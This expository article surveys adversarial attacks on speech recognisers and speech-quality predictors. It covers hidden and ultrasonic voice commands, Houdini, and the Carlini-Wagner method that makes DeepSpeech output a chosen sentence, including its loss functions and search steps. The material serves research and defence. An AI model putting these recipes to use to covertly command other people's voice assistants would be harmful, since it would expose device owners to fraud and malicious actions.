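# Adversarial examples in audio: attacks on speech recognition and attacks on speech quality metrics

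## Speech recognisers, quality predictors and adversarial examples

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered to change a machine-learning model's output in a way a listener would consider wrong. The alteration is usually a faint signal added to the original. A listener may hear no difference between the two versions, but the model returns different words or a very different score.

A recogniser (an automatic speech recognition system) turns audio into a transcript. Dictation software, captioning and voice assistants depend on recognisers. A quality predictor takes a recording and estimates the score that listeners would give it for how good it sounds. Engineers use quality predictors to compare noise suppressors, voice codecs and speech synthesisers without hiring a panel of listeners each time. Most research on audio adversarial examples has concerned recognisers, and attacks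 on quality predictors use methods from that research.

### Audio as a list of numbers

A digital recording is a list of samples, each giving the sound pressure at the microphone at one instant. Speech models commonly work with 16,000 samples per second, so a nine-second clip is a list of 144,000 numbers. A 16-bit audio file stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and software often rescales these to lie between −1 and 1. The perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the recording number by number. For the nine-second clip, the attacker can adjust 144,000 values.

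Speech is hard to analyse from raw samples, so many models first compute a short-time spectrum. They cut the recording into short overlapping frames and measure how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021) describes typical settings for a quality predictor built at Microsoft. Each frame lasts 20 milliseconds (320 samples), and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. A frame yields 161 values, one for every 50 Hz from 0 to 8,000 Hz, so nine seconds of audio becomes a grid of 900 by 161 numbers, known as a spectrogram. Other models merge neighbouring frequencies into "mel" bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, much as human hearing distinguishes low pitches more finely than high ones.

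All of this is ordinary arithmetic, so an attacker can use calculus to work out how to change each of the 144,000 samples to produce a desired change in the spectrogram, or in anything a neural network computes from it.

### From sound to sentence

A speech recogniser first converts the waveform into features such as a spectrogram. For each short stretch of audio, a neural network then uses the features to assign a probability to each member of an alphabet of possible outputs, and these probabilities sum to 1. The outputs may be single characters or tokens, which are short pieces of words. Halfway through the vowel of "go", for example, a network that outputs characters might assign 0.9 to "o" and divide the rest among other letters.

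A decoder then turns the table of probabilities into a sentence. The audio usually has many more frames than the sentence has letters, so the system needs a rule for merging repeats and skipping silence. CTC loss, a widely used training objective, includes such a rule. Other recognisers write the transcript one token at a time, choosing each token based on the audio and the tokens already written. The simplest decoder takes the most probable symbol at every step. More thorough decoders track several candidate sentences and may also favour word sequences that are common in the language.

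The probabilities behind a transcript change smoothly as the audio samples change, although the transcript changes only by whole words. Attackers with access to the network therefore alter the samples to shift these probabilities until the decoder outputs a different transcript.

### How listeners rate speech

The standard measure of speech quality is the mean opinion score (MOS). The procedures for collecting it go back to *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that is still in force. In the usual form of the test, each listener hears one clip and grades it 1 (bad), 2 (poor), 3 (fair), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). The MOS is the average of the listeners' grades, so grades of 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4 give a MOS of 4.0.

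Researchers run these tests in a laboratory or, more cheaply, over the internet with paid participants. The number of ratings per clip varies widely. For *NISQA*, Mittag, Naderi and colleagues (2021) collected 5 online ratings per file for their new training recordings, 30 per file for three of their test sets, and 24 per file in the laboratory for a set of real phone calls.

The MOS of a single clip is rather noisy when it is based on few ratings. Reddy and colleagues found that two runs of the same test on the same clips agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8. When they averaged the ratings over many clips from the same system, the correlation rose above 0.9. A MOS is therefore much more reliable for ranking systems than for grading a single recording, which is what an adversarial attack alters.

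In a variant of the test, listeners grade the speech, the background noise and the overall quality separately. Separate grades are useful because software that removes noise often damages the voice as well. In a 2021 noise suppression contest that Reddy and colleagues drew on for training data, one entry scored 1.00 higher than the untreated recordings for background noise but 1.03 lower for speech and 0.13 lower overall.

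ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) defines MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The listener has the original recording, labelled as such, and a set of unlabelled versions of it. These include the outputs of the systems under test, a hidden copy of the original, and two "anchors", which are copies with everything above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz removed. The listener switches freely between them and rates each on a scale from 0 to 100, divided into five bands from "bad" to "excellent". Clips last about ten seconds. The experimenter discards any listener who scores the hidden copy below 90 on more than 15% of the clips.

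MUSHRA can reveal differences that a MOS test would obscure, because listeners compare versions side by side. However, the ITU intends it for medium and large impairments, recommends a different procedure for small ones, and warns that a test may be invalid if most scores fall between 80 and 100. A perturbation meant to be barely audible should score in that range. A more direct test for such cases is to play listeners pairs of recordings and ask whether the two differ.

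### Metrics and models that stand in for listeners

Listening tests are slow and expensive, and engineers have long wanted a formula to replace them. Reference-based metrics, the older approach, compare processed speech with its clean original. The best known is PESQ. ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) specified it for narrow-band telephone networks and speech codecs, and ITU (2005) extended it to wideband audio between 50 and 7,000 Hz. ITU deleted the PESQ recommendations as out of date in January 2024 and now refers readers to a successor, but researchers still report PESQ scores. ESTOI (extended short-time objective intelligibility) instead estimates how much of the speech a listener would understand. It checks whether the energy in each frequency band rises and falls over short periods in the same pattern as in the clean original.

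Both metrics need a clean original, which real recordings do not come with, as Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) point out in *DNSMOS*. A quality predictor needs only the recording itself. To build one, researchers gather thousands of clips, collect a MOS for each, and train a neural network to predict it, typically by minimising the squared difference. The network can learn to rely on any property of the sound that goes along with high ratings in the training clips, even one that human listeners do not use. This is a large part of the reason to expect such models to be open to attack.

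Four quality predictors recur in the research:

- DNSMOS began as a single score for judging noise suppressors. The 2021 version, DNSMOS P.835, returns separate speech, background and overall scores. Reddy and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 rated clips, or 75 hours of audio. On new recordings its scores for whole systems correlated with human ratings at 0.94 to 0.98, and its scores for single clips at 0.71 to 0.83.
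- NISQA targets phone and internet calls. Besides an overall MOS it predicts four causes of trouble: noisiness, coloration (an unnatural tone), discontinuity (gaps and dropouts) and loudness. Mittag and colleagues trained it on 72,903 files from 59 datasets.
- UTMOS grades synthetic speech. Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, started from wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled audio, and trained it further on listeners' ratings of speech synthesisers and voice converters. It takes the raw waveform as input. Their contest entry combined many models, but according to *SAMOS* (2024), a paper on a later predictor, the version in wide use is a single network from that system, in simplified form.
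- SCOREQ also builds on wav2vec 2.0 but changes the training objective. Ragano, Skoglund and Hines (2024), in *SCOREQ*, show the network three clips at a time and train it to represent clips with similar ratings as near neighbours. A clip rated 2.0 should lie closer to one rated 1.5 than to one rated 3.0. A final layer then converts the representation into a MOS.

Ragano and colleagues designed SCOREQ because quality predictors are known to lose accuracy on kinds of speech or degradation that were absent from their training data. A model trained on telephone faults, for instance, may score synthetic voices inaccurately. These failures occur without any deliberate attack, and they matter more as predictors become more widely used. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, note that researchers now use such models both to report results and to train speech generators to maximise the predicted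 score.

### What makes an example adversarial

*On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples* (Lin, Tseng and Tsao, 2022) gives a definition that fits both speech recognisers and quality predictors. Let f be the model and x a recording. An adversarial example is a recording x + δ that is close to x by some measure, but for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). For a quality predictor, the definition must also require the difference to be large, because nearly any change to the samples will shift a continuous score slightly.

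Finding δ is an optimisation problem. With y as the output the attacker wants, it has this general form:

minimise S(x + δ, x) + c · T(f(x + δ), y), subject to D(δ) < ε

The term S measures how far the altered recording has moved from the original, and T measures how far the model's output still is from the target y. The constant c balances the two, and a larger c gives more weight to hitting the target. D measures the perturbation's size, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. The formula above contains both this limit and the penalty S, but some attacks use only the limit and cut δ back whenever it grows too large. Others use only the penalty. Huang and Toda recount that researchers later found this softer approach could succeed more often and with smaller distortions.

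An attacker who can compute gradients starts with a δ at or near zero and runs the altered recording through the model. The attacker then calculates how a small change in each sample would affect the total, moves every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats the process, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The resulting δ is tuned to one model and usually to one recording. Random noise of the same strength would rarely have the same effect.

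A targeted attack must produce an output chosen in advance, such as a particular sentence or a score of 1.0. An untargeted attack succeeds with any sufficiently wrong output, such as a garbled transcript. Targeted attacks on recognisers are generally harder because far fewer transcripts count as success.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and read the resulting transcripts or scores. The attacker can then try many small variations and keep those that help, or build the perturbation on a model they have and hope it also works on the hidden one, which is known as transfer. DNSMOS P.835, NISQA and UTMOS can be downloaded, so white-box attacks on them require no special access.

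### Decibels and audibility

Papers usually report the size of a perturbation in decibels, a logarithmic scale. The relative peak level, which is the measure D that Lin and colleagues use, compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording:

relative peak level = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x)

Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. The last column below applies to a 16-bit recording whose loudest sample is at the top of the range.

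| Relative peak level | Peak of δ as a share of the recording's peak | Peak of δ in 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 10% | 3,277 |
| −30 dB | 3.2% | 1,036 |
| −40 dB | 1% | 328 |

An attacker can build the limit into the perturbation. Lin and colleagues write each sample of δ as 0.03 · tanh(z) and search over z instead of δ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no sample of δ can exceed 0.03 in magnitude. For a recording scaled to a peak of 1, that keeps the relative peak level below −30 dB.

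A perturbation with a low relative peak level can still be audible, because the measure compares only the largest sample of each signal. A single click and a continuous hiss can have the same relative peak level. Speech also spends most of its time far below its peak. Suppose a recording peaks at 1 and has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, while the perturbation flips at random between 0.03 and −0.03 throughout. The perturbation's peak is 3% of the speech's, a relative peak level of about −30 dB, but on average the perturbation is only about 10 dB weaker than the speech, and most people would hear it as obvious noise. In a pause where the room noise has an amplitude of 0.001, the perturbation is thirty times stronger than the room noise.

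Whether a perturbation is audible also depends on its frequency. The ear is far more sensitive at a few thousand hertz than at the bottom of its range, and a loud sound can mask a fainter one close to it in pitch and time. Perturbations with the same decibel figure can therefore go unnoticed or spoil the recording, and it takes a listening test to tell which. That test matters more with a quality predictor because, as Huang and Toda point out, even slight noise in the waveform can make speech sound markedly worse.

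## The first attacks: hidden commands and untargeted noise

By 2015 many phones and watches listened continuously for an activation phrase such as "OK Google" and accepted commands from anyone who said it. A stranger could give a command to someone else's phone, but the owner would normally hear it and could step in. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked whether a sound could work as a command for the phone while its owner heard only noise. The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google".

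In Vaidya and colleagues' main scenario, a loudspeaker in a lift plays a strange sound, and a passenger's phone opens a malicious web page or texts a premium-rate number. An attacker could also put the sound in a broadcast or a popular online video. They did not try to make the sound inaudible, because recognisers usually discard sounds that are very faint or outside the frequency range of speech. They assumed that people would hear the noise and ignore it, as they do most unexplained electronic noises.

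### Noise that a phone obeys

The attack relies on the recogniser discarding much of the sound. Most recognisers of the time worked from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the spectrum. To compute them, the software measures the energy in each mel band of a short frame, takes logarithms, and applies a transform that describes the overall shape in a few numbers. This blurs together neighbouring frequencies and changes within the frame, so many different sounds have nearly the same MFCCs.

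Vaidya and colleagues computed the MFCCs of a spoken command with deliberately coarse settings, then inverted the calculation to get a waveform. The inversion cannot recover the lost detail and fills the gaps with noise. The result keeps the features that the recogniser measures but loses much of what a person needs to follow the words. The researchers adjusted four settings by hand: frame length, frame spacing, the number of frequency bands and the number of coefficients. The attack was black-box because they tested the results by submitting them to Google's online speech service to see which ones it still transcribed.

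They tested five commands on a Samsung Galaxy S4 phone, with loudspeakers about 30 cm away in a fairly quiet room. All the mangled commands they selected worked. They also paid online workers to transcribe the sounds, and counted how many phonemes (distinct speech sounds, such as the "k" in "cat") had to be changed to correct each transcript. More than 95% of workers transcribed the normal "OK Google" perfectly. For the mangled version, the median transcript needed as many corrections as the phrase has phonemes, which amounts to a complete misunderstanding. The gap was smaller for longer commands, where context helps, and people recognised "facebook.com" more often than the less famous "xkcd.com".

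These figures come from the best of many attempts, though a real attacker could be just as selective. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidates and kept 105 between them. The team then favoured those that online listeners found hardest.

### The 2016 study

The Georgetown group then joined researchers at Berkeley for a larger study, *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). It repeated the black-box attack under harder conditions and added a white-box attack on a different recogniser.

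For the black-box test, the researchers placed loudspeakers in a conference room, three metres from a Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 that both ran Google's recogniser. Other loudspeakers played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause, 15 dB quieter than the commands. Online workers transcribed the commands, with a bonus for each correct answer and no limit on replays. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript meant the same as the command, without knowing whether the worker had heard the normal or the hidden version.

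| Command | Recogniser, normal | Recogniser, hidden | Listeners, normal | Listeners, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three (black-box) | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |
| White-box commands | not tested | 82% | 74% | 0.3% |

The hidden "OK Google" worked as intended. The phones accepted it as often as the normal version, while people understood it only a quarter as often. The hidden "call 911" failed because people understood it better than the normal version. The researchers had chosen that recording believing it to be unintelligible, but they already knew what it said, and listeners who know the words tend to hear them. They also suggest that American workers may have recognised such a familiar phrase from very little. Excluding "call 911", the phones accepted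 70% of the hidden commands and listeners understood 24%. The phone acceptance rate for each command comes from only 40 trials.

The attack also failed when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the command was less than 5 dB louder than the background, because the phones no longer detected speech.

### Building a command from the recogniser's own model

The white-box attack targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of an older type that has no neural network. For each frame, Sphinx computes 13 MFCCs and 26 numbers that describe how they change over time. It estimates how likely each phoneme is to produce those 39 numbers. It then finds the most probable words using a hidden Markov model, which describes how one piece of a phoneme follows another.

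Carlini and colleagues first used gradient descent to find audio samples whose MFCCs matched those of a spoken command. The results were no better than those of the black-box attack. Two changes made the difference:

- They stopped copying the MFCCs of a real voice. Any sound that led Sphinx through the right sequence of phonemes would do, which gave the search many more sounds to choose from.
- They made each phoneme as short as possible. A phoneme in normal speech lasts about a dozen frames, but they aimed for four. The length of a phoneme makes little difference to a hidden Markov model and a great deal to a human listener.

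The algorithm built the command one frame at a time, choosing 160 new samples for each frame to bring its MFCCs as close as possible to the target.

Sphinx transcribed the resulting files correctly when it received them directly, but not when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded them. This was partly because the waveforms had sharp spikes that no loudspeaker could reproduce. The researchers penalised spikes in the search and modelled how the loudspeaker changed the MFCCs, but this was not enough. They finally included the loudspeaker in the search. The program played each frame, recorded it, measured how far the MFCCs were from the target, and corrected for the difference in the next attempt. With 50 attempts per frame, "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours to generate.

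Sphinx recognised that command 82 of the 100 times it was played, but this was a single file, played through the loudspeaker used to make it, half a metre from the microphone in a nearly silent room. The evidence on human understanding is broader. The judges accepted only one of 377 transcripts of white-box commands as having the right meaning, and three-quarters of the transcripts shared no words with the command. In another test, the researchers placed a hidden command between two phrases spoken by a person. Only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it, so most apparently did not take it for speech.

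People nearby would still hear a burst of something like white noise. Carlini and colleagues left open whether a working command could sound like music or something else harmless, and whether the white-box method would extend to neural-network recognisers.

### Commands in ultrasound

In August 2017, *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues) and *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal) both made ordinary spoken commands inaudible by shifting them up into ultrasound. Both attacks relied on the receiving device's microphone to shift the commands back.

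If v(t) is the voice signal, scaled to a suitable level, and f the frequency of an ultrasonic tone, the attacker plays

(1 + v(t)) · cos(2πft)

The tone's strength now rises and falls with the voice. Song and Mittal use a voice signal that reaches up to 8 kHz, which spreads the sound from 8 kHz below the tone to 8 kHz above it. They put the tone at 28 kHz or higher to keep all of the sound above 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of hearing.

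An ideal microphone would pass this on unchanged, and the device's low-pass filter, which blocks high frequencies, would remove it. Real microphones and amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, and their output also contains a small amount of the signal squared. Squaring the expression above gives

½ · (1 + 2v(t) + v(t)²) · (1 + cos(4πft))

Multiplying this out gives v(t) on its own, which is the voice at its original frequencies. It also gives some distortion from v(t)², and ultrasound, which the filter removes. Zhang and colleagues explain that the voice passes through because the microphone and amplifier come before the filter.

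After the microphone picks up an ultrasonic command, the recogniser receives it as an ordinary, slightly distorted command and transcribes it correctly. The attack exploits the difference between the microphone and the human ear, rather than between the recogniser and the ear as a hidden voice command does. A better speech model would not necessarily stop an ultrasonic attack, because the fault is in the hardware.

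### Small changes to existing recordings

Hidden and ultrasonic commands are new sounds, so they have no original recording x to resemble. Adversarial examples in the narrower sense, x + δ with a small δ, became a major topic in image recognition after 2013. The first audio versions targeted classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list.

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) attacked systems that classify music. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) attacked models that analyse how people speak rather than what they say, in order to identify a speaker, detect an emotion or find signs of illness. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes both attacks as untargeted.

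Untargeted attacks are less useful against a recogniser than against a classifier, where any wrong label may be a serious mistake. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker gains little by making a recogniser misspell "sentence" as "sentense". An untargeted attack on a recogniser therefore has to produce many errors. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be substituted, deleted or inserted to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words spoken.

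### Houdini

Gradient descent cannot maximise the word error rate directly, because a transcript changes only by whole words, so the gradient is almost always zero. An attacker can instead increase the CTC loss, which is smooth, but this does not guarantee more wrong words.

Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, designed a substitute that is smooth and still contains the error measure itself. Let y be the correct transcript, ŷ the transcript that the recogniser outputs, and g(x, ·) the score that the network gives to a transcript of recording x. The Houdini loss is

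P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here ℓ is the word error rate between the two transcripts, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is the probability that γ exceeds the gap between the two scores. It changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can trace its gradient back to the input. The second factor makes the gradient larger when the wrong transcript contains more errors.

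Suppose ŷ has a word error rate of 80%. If both transcripts have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.40. If the score of ŷ is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.98 and the loss is 0.78. As the gap widens, the loss approaches the word error rate but never exceeds it.

Cisse and colleagues tested the method on a neural network modelled on Deep Speech 2, a recogniser trained with CTC loss. The network had a word error rate of 12% on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English. They made two adversarial versions of each of the 2,620 test clips, one with CTC loss and one with Houdini, and pushed every clip towards the phrase "Forty Two". The limit ε is the largest change allowed to any single value.

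| Limit ε | Word error rate, CTC loss | Word error rate, Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

Houdini caused more errors at every perturbation size, and its advantage was greatest for the smallest. Cisse and colleagues do not convert ε into decibels, so we cannot compare these limits with the relative peak levels in later work.

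Cisse and colleagues ran a listening test in which about 100 people heard the original and the adversarial version of a clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. They were right 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper calls the difference not statistically significant, which may understate the evidence. Each of the 100 clips had at least nine listeners, and guessing would rarely do so well in 900 independent answers. Still, most people evidently could not tell the versions apart. The result applies to ε = 0.05, where the recogniser got just under half the words wrong. There is no comparable test for the perturbations that pushed the error rate to 96%.

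The perturbations also transferred to a recogniser that Cisse and colleagues could not inspect. They played clips made for their own network to an Android phone running Google Voice, which had transcribed the originals almost correctly. It transcribed one sentence that began "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". They print two such examples and no error rate, so the test shows that transfer is possible but not how common it is.

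Targeted attacks went much less well. When the target sounded like the original, the transcript moved towards it. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the network returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which is close to the target but doesn't match it. When the target sounded very different, the transcript was wrong but didn't resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech recognition than on the image models they had also attacked.

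At the end of 2017, an attacker who wanted a recogniser to return a particular sentence still had to synthesise a new sound or exploit the microphone. In early 2018, Carlini and Wagner were the first to show how to change any existing recording slightly so that a recogniser would return any sentence the attacker chose. They attacked a neural recogniser called DeepSpeech.

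## Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

Mozilla published its version of DeepSpeech with the trained parameters, so anyone could compute gradients through it. Carlini and Wagner attacked it by adapting a method they had built for image classifiers. Most of the new work was needed because the target was a sentence instead of a label.

### Why a sentence is a harder target than a label

An image classifier returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An attacker who wants the label "ostrich" changes the pixels to raise the probability of "ostrich".

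A recogniser cannot list every possible sentence, so DeepSpeech outputs probabilities for individual symbols rather than whole sentences. It divides each second of audio into 50 frames and gives, for each frame, the probabilities of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no character. A five-second clip has 250 frames, so there are 28²⁵⁰ possible symbol sequences, a number with more than 360 digits. Many of these sequences produce the same sentence.

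The transcript changes only by whole words, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The attacker needs a number that changes smoothly and measures how far the table of probabilities is from producing the target. DeepSpeech's developers needed such a number to train the network, and they used CTC loss.

### CTC alignments and loss

Hannun (2017) explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that connectionist temporal classification (CTC) deals with training data that includes the transcript of each clip but not the position of each character in the audio.

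An alignment assigns one symbol to every frame. To turn an alignment into text, the system merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks. If "–" is the blank, then "c c a – t t" and "c – a a a t" both reduce to "cat". A double letter needs a blank between its two copies, because "h e l – l o" reduces to "hello" but "h e l l o" reduces to "helo".

The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, one from each frame. The probability of a text is the sum over all the alignments that reduce to it, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

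CTC loss = −ln P(text)

Suppose that a network knows only the letters a and b, that the audio lasts three frames, and that the target is "ab". The network returns these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five alignments reduce to "ab":

| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
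| a b b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.144 |
| a – b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| a b – | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.072 |
| – a b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.054 |
| Total | | 0.486 |

The loss is −ln 0.486, or about 0.72. For the text "ba", the same table gives a probability of 0.031 and a loss of 3.47. An attacker who wanted "ba" would alter the audio to reduce this second loss. The loss is computed using sums, products and a logarithm, so it has a gradient with respect to every probability in the table.

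Real clips have far too many alignments to list. For a text of U characters with no double letters and a clip of T frames, Hannun gives the number of alignments as the binomial coefficient C(T + U, T − U). That is 5 in the example above, and about 10⁴⁰ for 50 characters over 100 frames. The computation is manageable because alignments that have produced the same text so far can share a running total. After two frames of the example, the alignments that have produced "a" have a total probability of 0.45, and the one that has produced "ab" has 0.24. The first group finishes as "ab" if frame 3 is a "b" (probability 0.6), and the second does if frame 3 is a "b" or a blank (0.9). The total is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.9, which is 0.486 again.

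The attack also depends on the choice of decoder. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame, can miss a text whose probability is spread over several alignments. If the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4 in each of two frames, greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing. The empty text has a probability of only 0.36, while the three alignments for "a" have a total probability of 0.64. Beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of each text's alignments, would output "a".

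### Searching for the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest δ that makes DeepSpeech output the target t. They measured quietness by the relative peak level, which Lin and colleagues later reused in their attack on DNSMOS. Gradient descent copes badly with a condition that is either met or not, so Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise (relative peak level of δ) + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t)

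In practice this version often oscillates without converging. Carlini and Wagner explain the same problem for images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Suppose the two largest samples of δ are 500 and 499. The peak depends only on the larger one, so gradient descent reduces that sample while the other can grow to 501. In the next round the reverse happens, and the peak never falls.

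They therefore penalised the energy of the whole perturbation and turned the peak into a fixed limit, τ:

minimise Σ δᵢ² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), subject to relative peak level of δ ≤ τ

The search then runs as follows:

1. Set τ high enough that the target is easy to reach.
2. Run gradient descent until DeepSpeech outputs the target.
3. Lower τ and continue the search.
4. Repeat until the search can no longer find a solution.

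The audio paper does not give the size of each cut to the limit. In the image attack, Carlini and Wagner reduced the limit by 10% after each success. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defences that includes a similar attack on DeepSpeech, cuts the limit by 20%, which lowers the peak by about 1.9 dB each time.

In each round of gradient descent, the attacker works backwards from the loss to the audio, computing how the loss depends on each probability in the table, how those probabilities depend on the network's input features, and how the features depend on the samples. DeepSpeech's features are a mel-based spectrum much like the MFCCs that the 2016 hidden-command attack had to match. That attack built its sound one frame at a time, but Carlini and Wagner optimised the whole recording at once. DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from frame to frame, so changing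 one sample can affect characters much later in the sentence.

Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 rounds. They also tried the fast gradient sign method, a shortcut that works on images. It computes the gradient once and moves every sample by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. On audio, the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off well short of the target. The method could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen one. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the nonlinearity of the feature extraction and of the many recurrent steps. The gradient at the original recording is reliable only for small changes, so the attack has to recompute it as the recording changes.

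This may also help explain why Cisse and colleagues got only near misses in 2017, when they used CTC loss to push recordings towards a target phrase. Carlini and Wagner credit their own result to strong iterative optimisation. In slides for a talk on the paper, they describe CTC loss as the only change needed to apply the image attack to speech, but then list several practical details that it also required. For example, the search treats samples as continuous numbers, and rounding them for a 16-bit file could undo the attack. They added random noise during the search so that the perturbation would not depend on such small differences.

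### A thousand attacks on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner evaluated their attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences. For each clip, they randomly chose ten incorrect target transcripts short enough to fit the clip's number of frames. They counted an attack as successful only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target exactly.

All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The perturbations' peak level averaged −31 dB relative to the recording's, or about 2.8% of its peak, and 95% of them were between −45 dB and −15 dB (0.6% to 18% of the peak). Each extra character in the target sentence required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Longer recordings were easier to attack, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, although Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical confidence.

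One attack took about an hour on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. The card could run ten attacks at once, which reduced the average time to a few minutes each. This is fast enough for someone preparing a file in advance, but far too slow to alter live speech.

The 100% success rate applies to DeepSpeech and may not hold for other recognisers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, ran the attack on Conformer-CTC, a more recent recogniser. They tried to make recordings of ten synthetic voice commands each transcribe as each of the other nine. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 90 cases, and the recordings had only about 38 times the energy of the perturbations (a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.8 dB). However, they used the attack as a baseline for their own method, and they do not report how many rounds they ran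 or how carefully they tuned it.

### A second stage with a fixed alignment

An attack succeeds once the target is more probable than every other sentence, but gradient descent on CTC loss keeps changing the audio after that, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary. In the three-frame example, greedy decoding already gives "ab", yet the loss is 0.72, and gradient descent would keep changing the audio to reduce it. The effect is much larger for a long sentence. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript became correct once the loss fell below 10, when the target's probability was still only about 0.005%.

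Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target of "ABCD" and a current transcript of "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but minimising CTC loss also makes the "A" more like an "A".

Their second stage uses a margin loss, which stops rewarding a symbol once it is in the lead. For each frame, the loss is

max(highest probability of any other symbol − probability of the target symbol, 0)

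The audio paper prints the two probabilities in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero whenever another symbol was more probable than the target. The order above follows the image attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

The margin loss requires a target symbol for every frame, so the attacker must choose one alignment in advance, and the choice affects the result. In the example, "a b b" has a margin loss of zero because its symbols already lead in all three frames. The alignment "a a b" reduces to the same text but has a loss of 0.1, because "b" leads "a" by 0.4 to 0.3 in the second frame. Testing every alignment would take far too long. Carlini and Wagner instead finish the first stage, take the most probable symbol in each frame of the resulting audio, and keep that alignment fixed. The second stage starts from the first stage's perturbation and makes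 it quieter.

They also replaced the single constant c with a separate weight for each position in the alignment:

minimise Σ δᵢ² + Σ cⱼ · (margin loss in frame j), subject to relative peak level of δ ≤ τ

Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant has to be large enough for the hardest one, so it pushes the easier ones more than necessary.

With the second stage, the mean level fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, which reduces the peak of the perturbation by more than half, to about 1.3% of the recording's peak. However, the audio is guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding. The margin loss ensures that one alignment has the most probable symbol in every frame, but beam search adds up the probabilities of many alignments and may find another sentence with a higher total. Carlini and Wagner report that beam search often returned a transcript that was closer to the target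 than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly.

Later researchers who use the attack for comparison sometimes omit the second stage. *TransferBreaker* (2026), for example, replaces the margin loss with the recogniser's sequence loss because transcripts vary in length.

### Dense text, music and silence

Carlini and Wagner also tested how many characters per second the attack could make DeepSpeech output. DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, or 50 per second, while someone speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 15 per second. The attack could reach the maximum rate with a mean perturbation level of −18 dB. At that rate, only one alignment is possible, with a new character in every frame, so the margin loss applies directly and the first stage is unnecessary. In their talk, they played a clip that DeepSpeech normally transcribes as a ten-word sentence.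 DeepSpeech transcribed the altered version as 36 words from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

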